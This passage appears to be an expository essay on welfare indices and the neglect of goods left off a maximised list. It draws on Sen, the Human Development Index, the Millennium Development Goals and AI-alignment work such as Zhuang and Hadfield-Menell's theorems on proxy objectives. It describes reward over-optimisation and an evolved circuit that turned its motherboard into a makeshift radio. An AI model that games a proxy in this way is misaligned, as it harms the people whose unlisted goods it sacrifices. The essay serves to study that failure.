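# Fixed lists of goods as objectives, and what happens to the goods they leave out

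## What a welfare index is, and three ways to use one

A welfare index is a rule that turns several facts about people's lives into a single number or ranking. The best-known is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990 and which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. Philosophers have also drawn up short lists of goods, mostly for other purposes, such as working out what a just society owes its citizens. People care about more than any short list contains, so philosophers and welfare economists both face the question of what happens to the goods left off the list, especially when somebody tries to maximize the listed ones.

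Suppose a planner has to compare two lives. Ana earns a middling wage, is in good health and has some evenings free. Ben earns more, has a bad back and works most weekends. The planner scores each of them from 0 to 100 on income, health and leisure, and weights the scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ana scores 60, 80 and 40, for a total of 62. Ben scores 80, 50 and 30, for a total of 61, so Ana is slightly better off. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Ben would have led by 69 to 62.

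An *attribute* is any feature of a person's situation, or of the world, that affects how good it is. Income, health and leisure are attributes, and so is having friends, which the planner's table leaves out. The *index* is the rule that combines the three scores into a single number, here 62 or 61. A *weight* is the number that sets how much a listed attribute counts relative to the others.

The table stops at three columns for a practical reason. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021), which explains how to score lives in order to rank government policies, starts from the fact that nobody can think through a whole possible world in detail. Analysts instead use a model in which each person has a bundle of a few attributes. Research on optimal taxation often includes only consumption and leisure, which leaves out health and the quality of the environment. Longer bundles are more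 accurate but harder to handle, and Adler and Decancq concede that the literature has no rigorous account of how to strike the balance. So although the planner may have had good reasons for stopping at three, the number did not come from a theory.

### What the weights do

Many of the indices in use are special cases of one formula, which Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, set out as follows:

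$$I(x) = \left(w_1 I_1(x_1)^{\beta} + \dots + w_m I_m(x_m)^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $x_j$ is what the person has of attribute $j$, and $I_j$ converts that amount to a score on a common scale, since dollars and years can't be added directly. The weights $w_j$ are zero or more and sum to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much having plenty of one good can make up for a shortage of another. At $\beta = 1$ the formula is a weighted average, which is what the planner used. At $\beta = 0$ it becomes a product, with each score raised to the power of its weight.

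The weights work as exchange rates. If the planner's average gives income a weight of 0.5 and leisure 0.2, one more point of income makes up for the loss of two and a half points of leisure, for every person, however little leisure they have left. The rate also depends on the common scale, and it can be one that nobody would have picked, even when the index's designers choose equal weights. The Human Development Index, in the version current when Decancq and Lugo wrote, gave its three parts equal weight and took the logarithm of income. By their calculation, an extra year of life expectancy then counted for as much as nearly 7,000 dollars of income per head in Belgium, but only about 300 dollars in Côte d'Ivoire.

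The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. Decancq and Lugo cite a study by Becker and colleagues, who ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on variables such as climate, health, security and economic performance. With the data held fixed, 134 of the cities could come first under some set of weights and 150 could come last, including 59 that could also come first.

The planner could keep three columns side by side without weighting them. Practitioners call this a dashboard, and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are an example. A dashboard leaves readers to balance the goods themselves. As Adler and Decancq point out, it also doesn't show whether the people in poor health are the same people who have low incomes. Like a weighted index, a dashboard can still leave goods out.

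### Means, constituents and measurements

Income is a means, which Ana wants for what it gets her. Friendship, on most views, is a constituent of a good life, meaning part of what a good life consists of. A survey answer about her health only measures her health. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) gives a rough test for identifying constituents, which is to raise one thing while holding everything else fixed and see whether the standard of living goes up. The result depends on one's theory of the standard of living. Someone who thinks it consists of pleasure will class income, good health and (Sen's example) a friendly bank manager together, as things that matter only through the pleasure they bring.

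A *proxy* is a quantity people use in place of what they really want because it is easier to state or measure. Means and measurements both serve as proxies, and both can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells a case of Sen's in which two people have the same resources, but one has a disability and must buy a wheelchair. She has less left for everything else, and she still can't go where a wheelchair won't. *The Capability Approach* concludes that means are reliable proxies only if people are equally able to convert them into what they want to do and be.

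Much of the philosophical debate about lists is about whether to count means or ends. *Primary goods* are the all-purpose means, such as money, that the political philosopher John Rawls thought citizens need whatever their plan of life. He used them instead of utility as his index of how well off people are for purposes of justice.

A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station, with no way to get there, lacks the capability to vote. Her cousin, who lives next door to the station but stays at home, has the capability without the functioning. Sen introduced these terms but declined to fix a list of capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote the well-known list.

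The two vocabularies overlap more than one would expect from their labels. Nine observes in *Measuring Justice* that the distinction blurs as soon as one examines how a theory works, because it is hard to discuss ends without considering means.

### Welfarism and the Pareto principle

So far the planner has compared one person with another. To rank whole states of affairs that involve many people, the planner needs another principle. *Welfarism* is the view that states of affairs should be judged only by how well off individuals are in them. Utilitarianism is the welfarist view that ranks states by total well-being, while another welfarist view might consider only the person who is worst off. Holtug (2003), in *Welfarism*, warns that writers often use the name for separate ideas without distinguishing them. One is that the goodness of a state depends only on facts about well-being; another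 is that only well-being has value in itself. Someone who thinks unequal well-being is bad in itself can accept the first idea and deny the second.

Under the *Pareto principle*, one state is better than another if everyone is better off in it. Sen states a stronger version, which requires only that one person gains and nobody loses. He treats this version as an instance of what he calls dominance, meaning that an option ranks higher than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other.

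Dominance is attractive because it needs no weights, but it does need a complete list. Sen says that those who dispute the Pareto principle, himself included, accept dominance reasoning but dispute that individual utilities are the only things of value in ranking states of affairs. The planner faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A reform that raised Ben's income, health and leisure would dominate the status quo across the whole table, but Ben could still be worse off if he lost his friends as a result.

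### Comparing, guaranteeing, maximising

A planner who has a list of goods can use it in at least three ways. The planner can use it to compare people's situations, or to guarantee everyone a minimum of each good. Such a minimum is a *threshold*, a level that must be secured but need not be exceeded. The planner can also adopt the index as a *maximand*, the quantity that a decision-maker or system tries to make as large as possible.

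These uses can lead to opposite conclusions from the same utility numbers, even when nothing is missing from the list. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen describes a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as his neighbour, a "pleasure-wizard". If we compare the two at equal incomes, the disabled man is worse off. If we set a minimum level of utility and he is below it, he has a claim to support. But if we maximise the sum of their utilities, income moves from him to his neighbour, who gets more utility from each extra unit of income.

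Leaving a good out of a welfare index does different damage depending on how the index is used. Suppose Ana has moved to a city where she knows nobody, while Ben lives among old friends.

When the planner compares Ana and Ben, leaving out friendship produces a wrong ranking. Ana's one-point lead would vanish if the planner gave friendship any serious weight. The size of the error depends on how unevenly the missing good is spread. If everyone had the same amount of friendship, leaving it out of a weighted average would not change the ranking. The error is at first only one of description, because Ben keeps his friends even though the planner misjudges how well off he is.

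When a planner uses the list to set thresholds, a person can meet every minimum and still lack a good that isn't listed. If the planner guarantees 50 points of income, 50 of health and 30 of leisure, both Ana and Ben pass, and Ana's loneliness gives her no claim to help. But once everyone meets the minimums, nothing in the list calls for a further sacrifice of friendship, so the pressure on unlisted goods is limited. Sen had this sort of use in mind for what he called basic capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that they matter less for ranking living standards than for "deciding on a cut-off point" in assessing poverty. The formula above becomes an index of poverty if its inputs are shortfalls from a minimum instead of achievements.

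Vallentyne argues in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being* that a threshold does not make it harmless to leave goods out. Any functioning could affect the quality of somebody's life in some circumstances. Singing beautifully, for example, can greatly improve a life, though a good life doesn't require it. So even a theory that asks only for "enough" should first count everything that contributes to the value of a person's opportunities. His threshold applies to that total value, whereas the planner's scheme sets one for each good separately. But Vallentyne is writing about basic principles of justice. He grants that public policy has to concentrate on the capabilities that are most important and easiest to assess, and this concession applies to a planner working with a budget and a survey.

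Maximizing the index removes the limit. Suppose the planner can pay people to move to better-paid jobs in distant cities. Ben moves, and his income score rises from 80 to 90, which raises his index from 61 to 66. His friendships end, but the index stays at 66 because it gives friendship a weight of zero. A second move that added one point of income and ended every friendship he had made since the first would count as a further gain of half a point. The amount of friendship the planner would trade for one point of income is the weight on income divided by the weight on friendship. Because the divisor is zero, no loss of friendship is too large to accept for one more point of income. The planner also has no reason to stop at any level of income.

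Giving friendship a weight of zero leads to its loss only if it competes with the listed goods for something, which in Ben's case is his time and where he lives. A maximiser looks for ways to trade friendship for those goods, whereas someone who is only comparing Ana with Ben has no occasion to. Neither Rawls nor Nussbaum proposed a list as the sole quantity to maximise, so an objection to maximising a short list is not by itself an objection to either of them.

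### Unlisted, underweighted, mismeasured

A good can be on an index's list and still be counted wrongly, and the remedy depends on what went wrong. An *omitted good* matters to welfare but is missing from the index or has no weight in it. Friendship is an omitted good in the planner's example. Leisure is in the table, but it is underweighted if 0.2 is too low. Health is also in the table, perhaps with the right weight, but its score might come from a badly worded questionnaire.

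Formally, omission is underweighting taken to the limit. Decancq and Lugo remark that an index with equal weights on its listed goods gives a weight of exactly zero to all the others. The last step down to zero can still make a large difference. Suppose the planner uses the product form of the index and gives friendship a weight of only 0.05. Each time Ben's friendship score falls to a tenth of what it was, his index drops by about 11 per cent, and if the score reaches zero the whole index goes to zero. A small weight is enough to make the good count for more as it runs out. With a weight of zero this never happens, whatever the formula. (Nor does it happen in a plain weighted average, where losing 50 points of friendship at a weight of 0.05 costs 2.5 points and that is the end of it.)

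An index can also underweight a good without anyone deciding that it should. Some analysts set weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of variables accounting for the most variation in the data. It gives low weights to attributes that correlate weakly with the rest. Decancq and Lugo report the objection that one reason to measure several things is that important parts of life do not vary together. If friendship correlated weakly with income and health, the method would give it a low weight, even though that weak correlation is a reason to include it.

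Mismeasurement is harder to notice, because the attribute is on the list and has a reasonable weight. Sen describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen uses him to argue that happiness can't be the only thing that counts in a standard of living. The same man would also mislead a planner who listed health but measured it by asking people how satisfied they were with theirs. He would say he was satisfied, and the planner would record a high score. A medical examination would correct the score without changing the list or the weights.

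## When maximising a partial list harms what it leaves out

Ben lost his friends because friendship competed with income for his time, and the planner's index gave the loss no weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when maximising an incomplete list makes a person worse off than she was at the start, and when the damage has no limit. Their paper, which first appeared in the 2020 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is about AI systems that pursue an objective somebody else has written. The mathematics applies equally well to a planner with a welfare index.

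### Attributes, resources and a proxy

In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that a person ("the human") cares about. Her true utility $U$ rises when any attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The attributes draw on common resources. A function $R$ measures how far a state's use of resources exceeds the supply, so a state is feasible only if $R \le 0$. Raising any attribute uses more resources and so increases $R$. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, its floor.

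The human can't change the world herself or write down everything she cares about. She picks $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$, and gives a "robot" a proxy utility function that depends only on those $J$. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and eventually maximises proxy utility, or increases it without limit if it has no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works. The proxy is an index used as a maximand, and the other $L - J$ attributes are omitted goods.

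The model has only one human, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences for later work. To apply their results to a whole society, we have to read $U$ as the correct ranking of social states, whatever that turns out to be.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers ask the system to maximise A + B.

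Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. This uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. Suppose also that the system raises A and B equally and takes the resources equally from C and D.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy: A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
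| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximising the incomplete objective at first raises true utility from 16 to 20, the highest value any feasible state can have. After that, the proxy gains another 4.1 while true utility falls by 5.9. The proxy rises in every row, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of attributes, and true utility ended below its starting level each time. The same happens with the numbers here, because maximising any two of the four attributes brings those two to 7.07 and the others to zero. But the outcome depends on how many attributes are maximised. Maximising A alone would end with a true utility of 10. Maximising A + B + C would end at 17.3, which is better than the start even though D falls to zero.

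The starting point also matters. From (0, 0, 0, 10), where true utility is only 10, fully maximising A + B would be an improvement. The example shows that maximising an incomplete list can overshoot, and that it can do net harm to people who began with a reasonable balance of goods. The harm is limited in this example because lowering an attribute reduces the sum of squares only while that attribute is above zero. Zero is therefore the natural floor, and maximising A + B can't bring true utility below 14.1.

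### Omitted goods end at their floor

C and D fell to zero, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this result. For any continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute, if the robot's changes converge on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose the process settled at a state where diversity was still above its floor. Every attribute uses resources, so lowering diversity slightly would free some for the robot to spend on ad revenue. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the process can't have settled at the old one.

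Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. The omitted attribute may have been worth so little, relative to the resources it used, that a fully informed planner would also have given it up. Theorem 1 describes where omitted goods end up but doesn't establish how much that matters.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may find the solution highly undesirable. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, quotes the remark and gives an intuition from linear programming, where the maximum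 of an objective always occurs at a corner of the feasible region, or along an edge that includes its corners.

Russell is right to say "often", because leaving out a variable can be harmless. Suppose a planner maximises $x$, which can't exceed 5, while $y$ can take any value from 0 to 10 whatever $x$ is. Every point with $x = 5$ is then equally good for the planner, including those with a moderate $y$. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, every attribute draws on the same resources, so the omitted ones go down.

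### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about how bad the outcome can be. Pick any level of true utility $u$, as low as you like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem "$u$-costly" if maximising the proxy is certain to bring true utility to $u$ or below eventually. Their theorem is that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every $u$, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least $u$ is compact.
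- For every $u$, every continuous increasing proxy based on an incomplete list, and every omitted attribute, the problem is $u$-costly provided that the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Here, that means if you change the world enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$.

A state is acceptable if its true utility is at least $u$. If the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score in that set. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy score further by shifting a little from an omitted good to a listed one. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end in an unacceptable state, whatever method it uses.

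The theorem requires a low floor because the proof depends on that last reduction in the omitted good being possible. If the omitted good is already at its floor in the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, the robot may be unable to reduce it further, in which case true utility stays at $u$ or above.

In a second example, the loss has no limit. There are two goods, neither with a floor, and true utility is $x + y$, subject to $e^x + e^y \le 2e$. The best feasible state is (1, 1), with utility 2. Suppose the robot starts there and maximises $x$ alone. For any $x$ it reaches, $y$ can be at most $\ln(2e - e^x)$.

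At $x = 1.6$, $y$ has fallen to about −0.73 and true utility is about 0.87. At $x = 1.69$, $y$ is about −4.07 and utility is about −2.4. Raising $x$ by another 0.003, to 1.693, lowers $y$ by roughly three more units and brings utility to about −5.4. The listed good can never reach 1 + ln 2 (about 1.6931), but the robot keeps getting closer, and true utility falls for as long as it continues.

The exponentials can be read as amounts of money, with $X = e^x$ spent on one good and $Y = e^y$ on another. The constraint is then a fixed budget, and true utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, so each doubling of spending on a good adds the same benefit. Maximising $x$ means moving the whole budget to the first good. As spending on the second approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does utility.

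Spending on a good can't go below zero, but that doesn't limit the harm if having none of the good is unboundedly bad. Something like that is plausible for food. It is less so for friendship, since Ben without friends is badly off but could be worse off still. In the example, maximising $x$ lowers true utility from 2 to 1.49 if $y$ can't go below 0, and to −3.3 if $y$ can't go below −5. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 comes from considering lower and lower floors. For an actual good with a fixed floor, we would have to estimate the loss separately.

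Compactness can also fail, and then true utility may not fall even if the robot neglects $y$ completely. Suppose utility is still $x + y$ but the constraint is $x + y \le 2$. The robot can trade $y$ for $x$ one for one forever. As long as it wastes nothing, true utility stays at 2 while $y$ falls without limit, because each unit of $x$ makes up for the lost unit of $y$. The feasible states with a utility of at least 2 form an infinitely long line, which isn't compact. The loss of utility can grow without limit only if the trades get worse as the robot continues.

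### Sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how good a trade is with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. For attribute $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

The first factor is the true utility gained from a little more of the attribute, and the second divides that gain by the resources the extra amount uses. Sensitivity is therefore the change in true utility per unit of resources moved into or out of the attribute.

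In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At the start, moving a small amount of resources from C to A gains utility at a rate of 1/2 and loses it at a rate of only 1/14. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every sensitivity is 1/10, so moving resources no longer raises utility. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the rates have reversed, and each small move loses seven times what it gains. The system continues because its objective includes the gain to A but leaves out the loss to C.

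Proposition 1 of the paper uses sensitivity to give a test for the compactness condition. The condition holds if three things are true:

1. Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
2. Both $U$ and $R$ are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
3. An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

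Under these assumptions, a robot that keeps raising the listed goods produces smaller and smaller benefits, using resources that would have done more good where they were. The test is sufficient but not necessary. The example with exponentials fails the third requirement, because an extra unit of $y$ uses hardly any resources once $y$ is very low. Compactness still holds there, because neither good can exceed 1.6931, and so neither can be below $u - 1.6931$ in any state with utility of at least $u$.

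The first requirement is reasonable for many goods on welfare lists. An extra thousand dollars, for example, usually does less for someone who already has a lot of money. Separability is much harder to accept, because it excludes the many cases in people's lives where one good makes another more valuable or easier to produce.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists often discuss such failures as examples of Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997. For most of its history it was an adage without a precise statement, and "law" is too strong a word for it.

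Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. They represent optimisation by considering only cases where $M$ exceeds a cut-off, then raising the cut-off. The effect on $G$ depends on how $G$ and $\xi$ vary and how they are related.

Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, when the cut-off $m$ is high, the average goal value among the cases that pass it is about $0.8m$, so selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal. Yet as the cut-off rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among those cases shrinks towards zero, so the measure does stop being informative. They call this the benign case.

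In Majka and El-Mhamdi's "strong" case, the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. They assume that the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are comparatively common, and that large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Nearly all the very high proxy scores then come from large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the weight of the error's tail, relative to the goal's, separates the harmless cases from the useless and harmful ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the way the error depends on the goal also matters. In their example of the strong case, this dependence makes the goal fall faster when the tail is lighter.

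Leaving out a good can cause this kind of error. If the proxy is A + B and the goal is A + B + C + D, the error is −(C + D). Along the path in the table, it rises from −14 to 0 as the proxy rises. But in the statistical approach, someone picks from a range of options, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot reallocates a fixed stock of resources. This difference matters for welfare indices. If a planner picks the highest-scoring of several existing towns, that town may well be friendly too, since good things can go together. But a planner who rebuilds a town to raise its score will at some point have to give up one thing to get more of another.

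### When the omitted good helps produce a listed one

Friendship might survive a planner who cares only about health, if having friends keeps people healthy. Suppose Ben divides ten free hours a week between exercise ($E$) and friends ($F$), and his health equals $E^{0.8}F^{0.2}$. A planner who maximises his health will give him eight hours of exercise and two hours with friends. With no time for friends, his health would be zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply here, because they assume that more of one attribute never makes another easier to increase.

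The protection is partial, because two hours is the right amount for Ben's health but too little if friendship also matters in itself. The protection is also fragile, because a pill with the same effect on health would remove the planner's reason to leave Ben any time with his friends.

Adding useful means to the list as goods in their own right can also cause harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends in the objective led to poor results by the true standard. Income, for instance, is useful because it buys good things, but a planner who rewards it for its own sake could end up with people who keep earning and never buy them.

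Economists studied the case of goods that help each other much earlier, in the theory of incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover. In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and the school can measure only the results of the first. The best rate of reward for test results is

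$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each task. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the teacher's private cost of effort. The important one is $C_{12}$, which is positive if effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and negative if it lowers that cost. The denominator accounts for the teacher's aversion to risk ($r$) and the noise in the test scores ($\sigma_1^2$).

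Suppose the test is free of noise, so the denominator is 1, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 10. If the tasks compete, with $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$, the best rate is 10 − 5 = 5, half of what the school would pay if the tasks were unrelated. If they complement each other, with a ratio of −0.5, the best rate is 15. The school should then reward test scores beyond their own value, because the extra effort carries over to the work it can't measure. Whether to reward a partial measure strongly therefore depends on how the teaching tasks affect each other, as well as on what the measure leaves out.

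### When resources do not compete

An hour that teachers spend drilling for a test is an hour they can't spend on discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also examined the extreme case, in which the worker has a single stock of attention to divide as he likes. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If he gives those no attention, the job is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his attention into speed, because nothing else pays. The homeowner therefore does best to offer a fixed wage with no bonus.

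This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay. Up to a point, the contractor doesn't mind working, and he will divide that effort as the homeowner asks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot acts only on the proxy, so weakening the incentive wouldn't lead it to look after the omitted goods.

Another solution is to separate the resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The first worker can then earn a strong bonus without taking time from the second worker's tasks. A government could similarly pay for parks and clubs from a fund that the department in charge of raising incomes can't spend. If friendship depended only on that fund, the department could safely leave friendship out of its index.

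But people who draw up an objective may be wrong about which things compete. Soares describes how, in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead used the printed tracks on its own motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody had considered that the tracks might be relevant. One should therefore rely less on an omitted good being unaffected as the search for ways to raise the listed goods gets stronger.

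### When the floor is high

Theorem 2 requires a low floor, and laws and customs can set a higher one than nature does. In the recommender example, suppose a rule keeps C and D from falling below 4. Maximising A + B then brings A and B to about 5.8 each, and true utility ends at 19.7, close to the best possible. The rule needn't be precise, because any common floor above 1 and below 7 leaves users better off than they were at the start. Even a rule that kept diversity at 4 or above but didn't cover well-being would leave true utility at 17.0.

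These figures suggest that maximising some goods while setting floors for others can prevent much of the damage. They depend on the starting point and the symmetry of the example, so they don't show that rough floors always suffice. However, the planner has to think of a good such as C before she can set a floor for it, though she doesn't need to know its correct weight.

### When optimisation stops early

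Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot always reaches the maximum. Real planners run out of money or time, which would help users in the recommender example, because stopping anywhere between the start and (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves them better off than continuing to the maximum. Developers of language models see the same pattern when they train a chatbot to score well with a "reward model" that predicts which answers people will like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this method, defines over-optimisation as the true objective first improving and then getting worse as the proxy (here, the reward model's score) rises.

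Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general account of why limited optimisation can help. They consider a very capable system that maximises a fixed objective for scoring outcomes. Such an objective can fail even if it depends on every attribute, because it can still contain too little information about what people want. They prove a lower bound on the information the objective needs for the system to do better than a given safety level. The bound is very large when acceptable outcomes are rare and no particular outcome is likely to be attainable. An objective that identifies only one good outcome is of little use if that outcome is impossible, so the objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

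They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. A system that only partly optimises a poor objective, and otherwise stays close to how an uninformed system would behave, can do better than the uninformed system. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some degree of optimisation achieve this, as long as some of the uninformed system's possible behaviours are better than others.

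The lower bound in the main theorem depends on a strong assumption, that learning one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. But a welfare list generalises far more widely than that. If more health is better in one life, it is probably better in most others, so a short list could give a good deal of information about a vast number of outcomes. Their bound therefore can't be used to calculate how long a list of human goods would have to be.

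Goldilocks' Law shows that a good stopping point exists for some proxy. A planner who already has a proxy would still have to find where to stop. In the recommender example, the best point is when the proxy reaches 10, but the proxy rises smoothly from 2 to 14.1 and doesn't change in any noticeable way there. The designers could recognise that point only by looking at diversity and well-being, which they had left out because both were hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, holding the omitted attributes steady or revising the proxy at intervals, also require somebody to track more than the proxy.

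## What happened when fixed lists became targets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict that goods left off the list will be neglected. To test this on real ministers and hospital managers, we need a case in which someone gained by raising the listed goods and someone else recorded an unlisted one. Such cases are scarce because the bodies that compile welfare indices mostly just publish them, and few governments try to maximise one.

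Accounts of what targets do tend to mix up three effects. A hospital can move staff from work that doesn't count towards a target to work that does, which Kelman and Friedman call effort substitution in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, a study of English emergency departments. It can also make its figures look better than its work, which they call gaming. Or its managers may never look at an unlisted good, which may then stay at the same level. The theorems predict only effort substitution. Auditors can catch false figures, but this doesn't help patients whose appointments no target covers.

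### An index without a reward

The Human Development Index is a poor test of whether fixed lists lead to neglect of the goods they leave out. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, notes that people in rich and poor countries watch its yearly rankings keenly, and that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has documented many examples of its influence on policymakers and others. But the index carries no formal reward or penalty, so if a country with a rising score has neglected something else, it is hard to attribute the neglect to the index.

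What critics have examined closely is the advice the index would give to a government that did try to maximise it. Until 2010 the index was a plain average of its three scores. The UNDP then switched to the product form:

$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{life}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, showed that switching to multiplying the index's components greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, even though multiplying makes shortages harder to offset and so seems to protect scarce goods. The new formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

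A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an index scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, and the logarithm of income on a scale from 160 to 100,000 dollars a head. In the product form, an extra year of life is worth

$$\frac{y\,\ln(y/160)}{L-20}$$

dollars a head, where $y$ is income and $L$ is life expectancy. In a country with an income of 320 dollars and a life expectancy of 50, that comes to about 7 dollars. The old average would have given about 32. In a country with 40,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80, the figure hardly moves, going from about 3,960 dollars to 3,680. A product responds most to whichever score is lowest, and in a very poor country that is income. So the formula protects scarce income at the expense of years of life. A government in the poor country that maximised this index would accept a one-year fall in life expectancy for eight dollars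 a head.

Life expectancy is on the list, so the index underweights it rather than omitting it. The underweighting matters only if somebody acts on the index. Francisco Rodriguez of the UNDP defended the index on roughly these grounds. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) reports that Rodriguez considered the trade-offs irrelevant to the index and thought it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion found this puzzling, because Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs.

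Both men have a point, depending on what the index is for. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply to Ravallion in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, compares the Human Development Index with the alternatives he preferred. The alternatives have more sensible trade-offs, but the index ranks countries more sensibly. Someone who only wants to compare countries could reasonably keep the index, while a planner who wants to maximise something should worry more about the trade-offs, because the planner would act on them.

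### From monitoring list to agenda

The Millennium Development Goals began as a list for reporting and became a plan. The United Nations introduced them in 2001 to track the promises of its Millennium Declaration, and they eventually had eight goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators, mostly with a deadline of 2015. One target was to halve the proportion of people who go hungry. The original purpose was to "harmonize reporting" (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein 2013, *The Power of Numbers*), but by 2005 the UN was urging countries to revise their poverty strategies to meet the targets. Aid money and reputations were at stake, though nobody lost a job over a missed target. For a time, much of the debate about development was over which countries were on pace.

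*The Power of Numbers* collects 11 case studies, each on one goal or target. The researchers traced where each came from, how it affected policy and funding worldwide, and how it changed the way people talked about the problem. They judged the results by human rights and human development standards. They could not compare these results with a world without the goals, so the studies are better at showing what changed than why.

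Some goods were missing from the start because they were hard to count. With very few exceptions, the UN admitted only targets that had agreed indicators and robust data. That ruled out the Declaration's aims on democracy, freedom of the media and violence against women. Other goods had been on earlier agendas but lost attention. The case study on primary schooling found that the target of universal enrolment sidelined adult literacy, early childhood education, secondary education and the quality of teaching. The case study on maternal health found that a target for reducing deaths in childbirth displaced a much broader programme of sexual and reproductive health.

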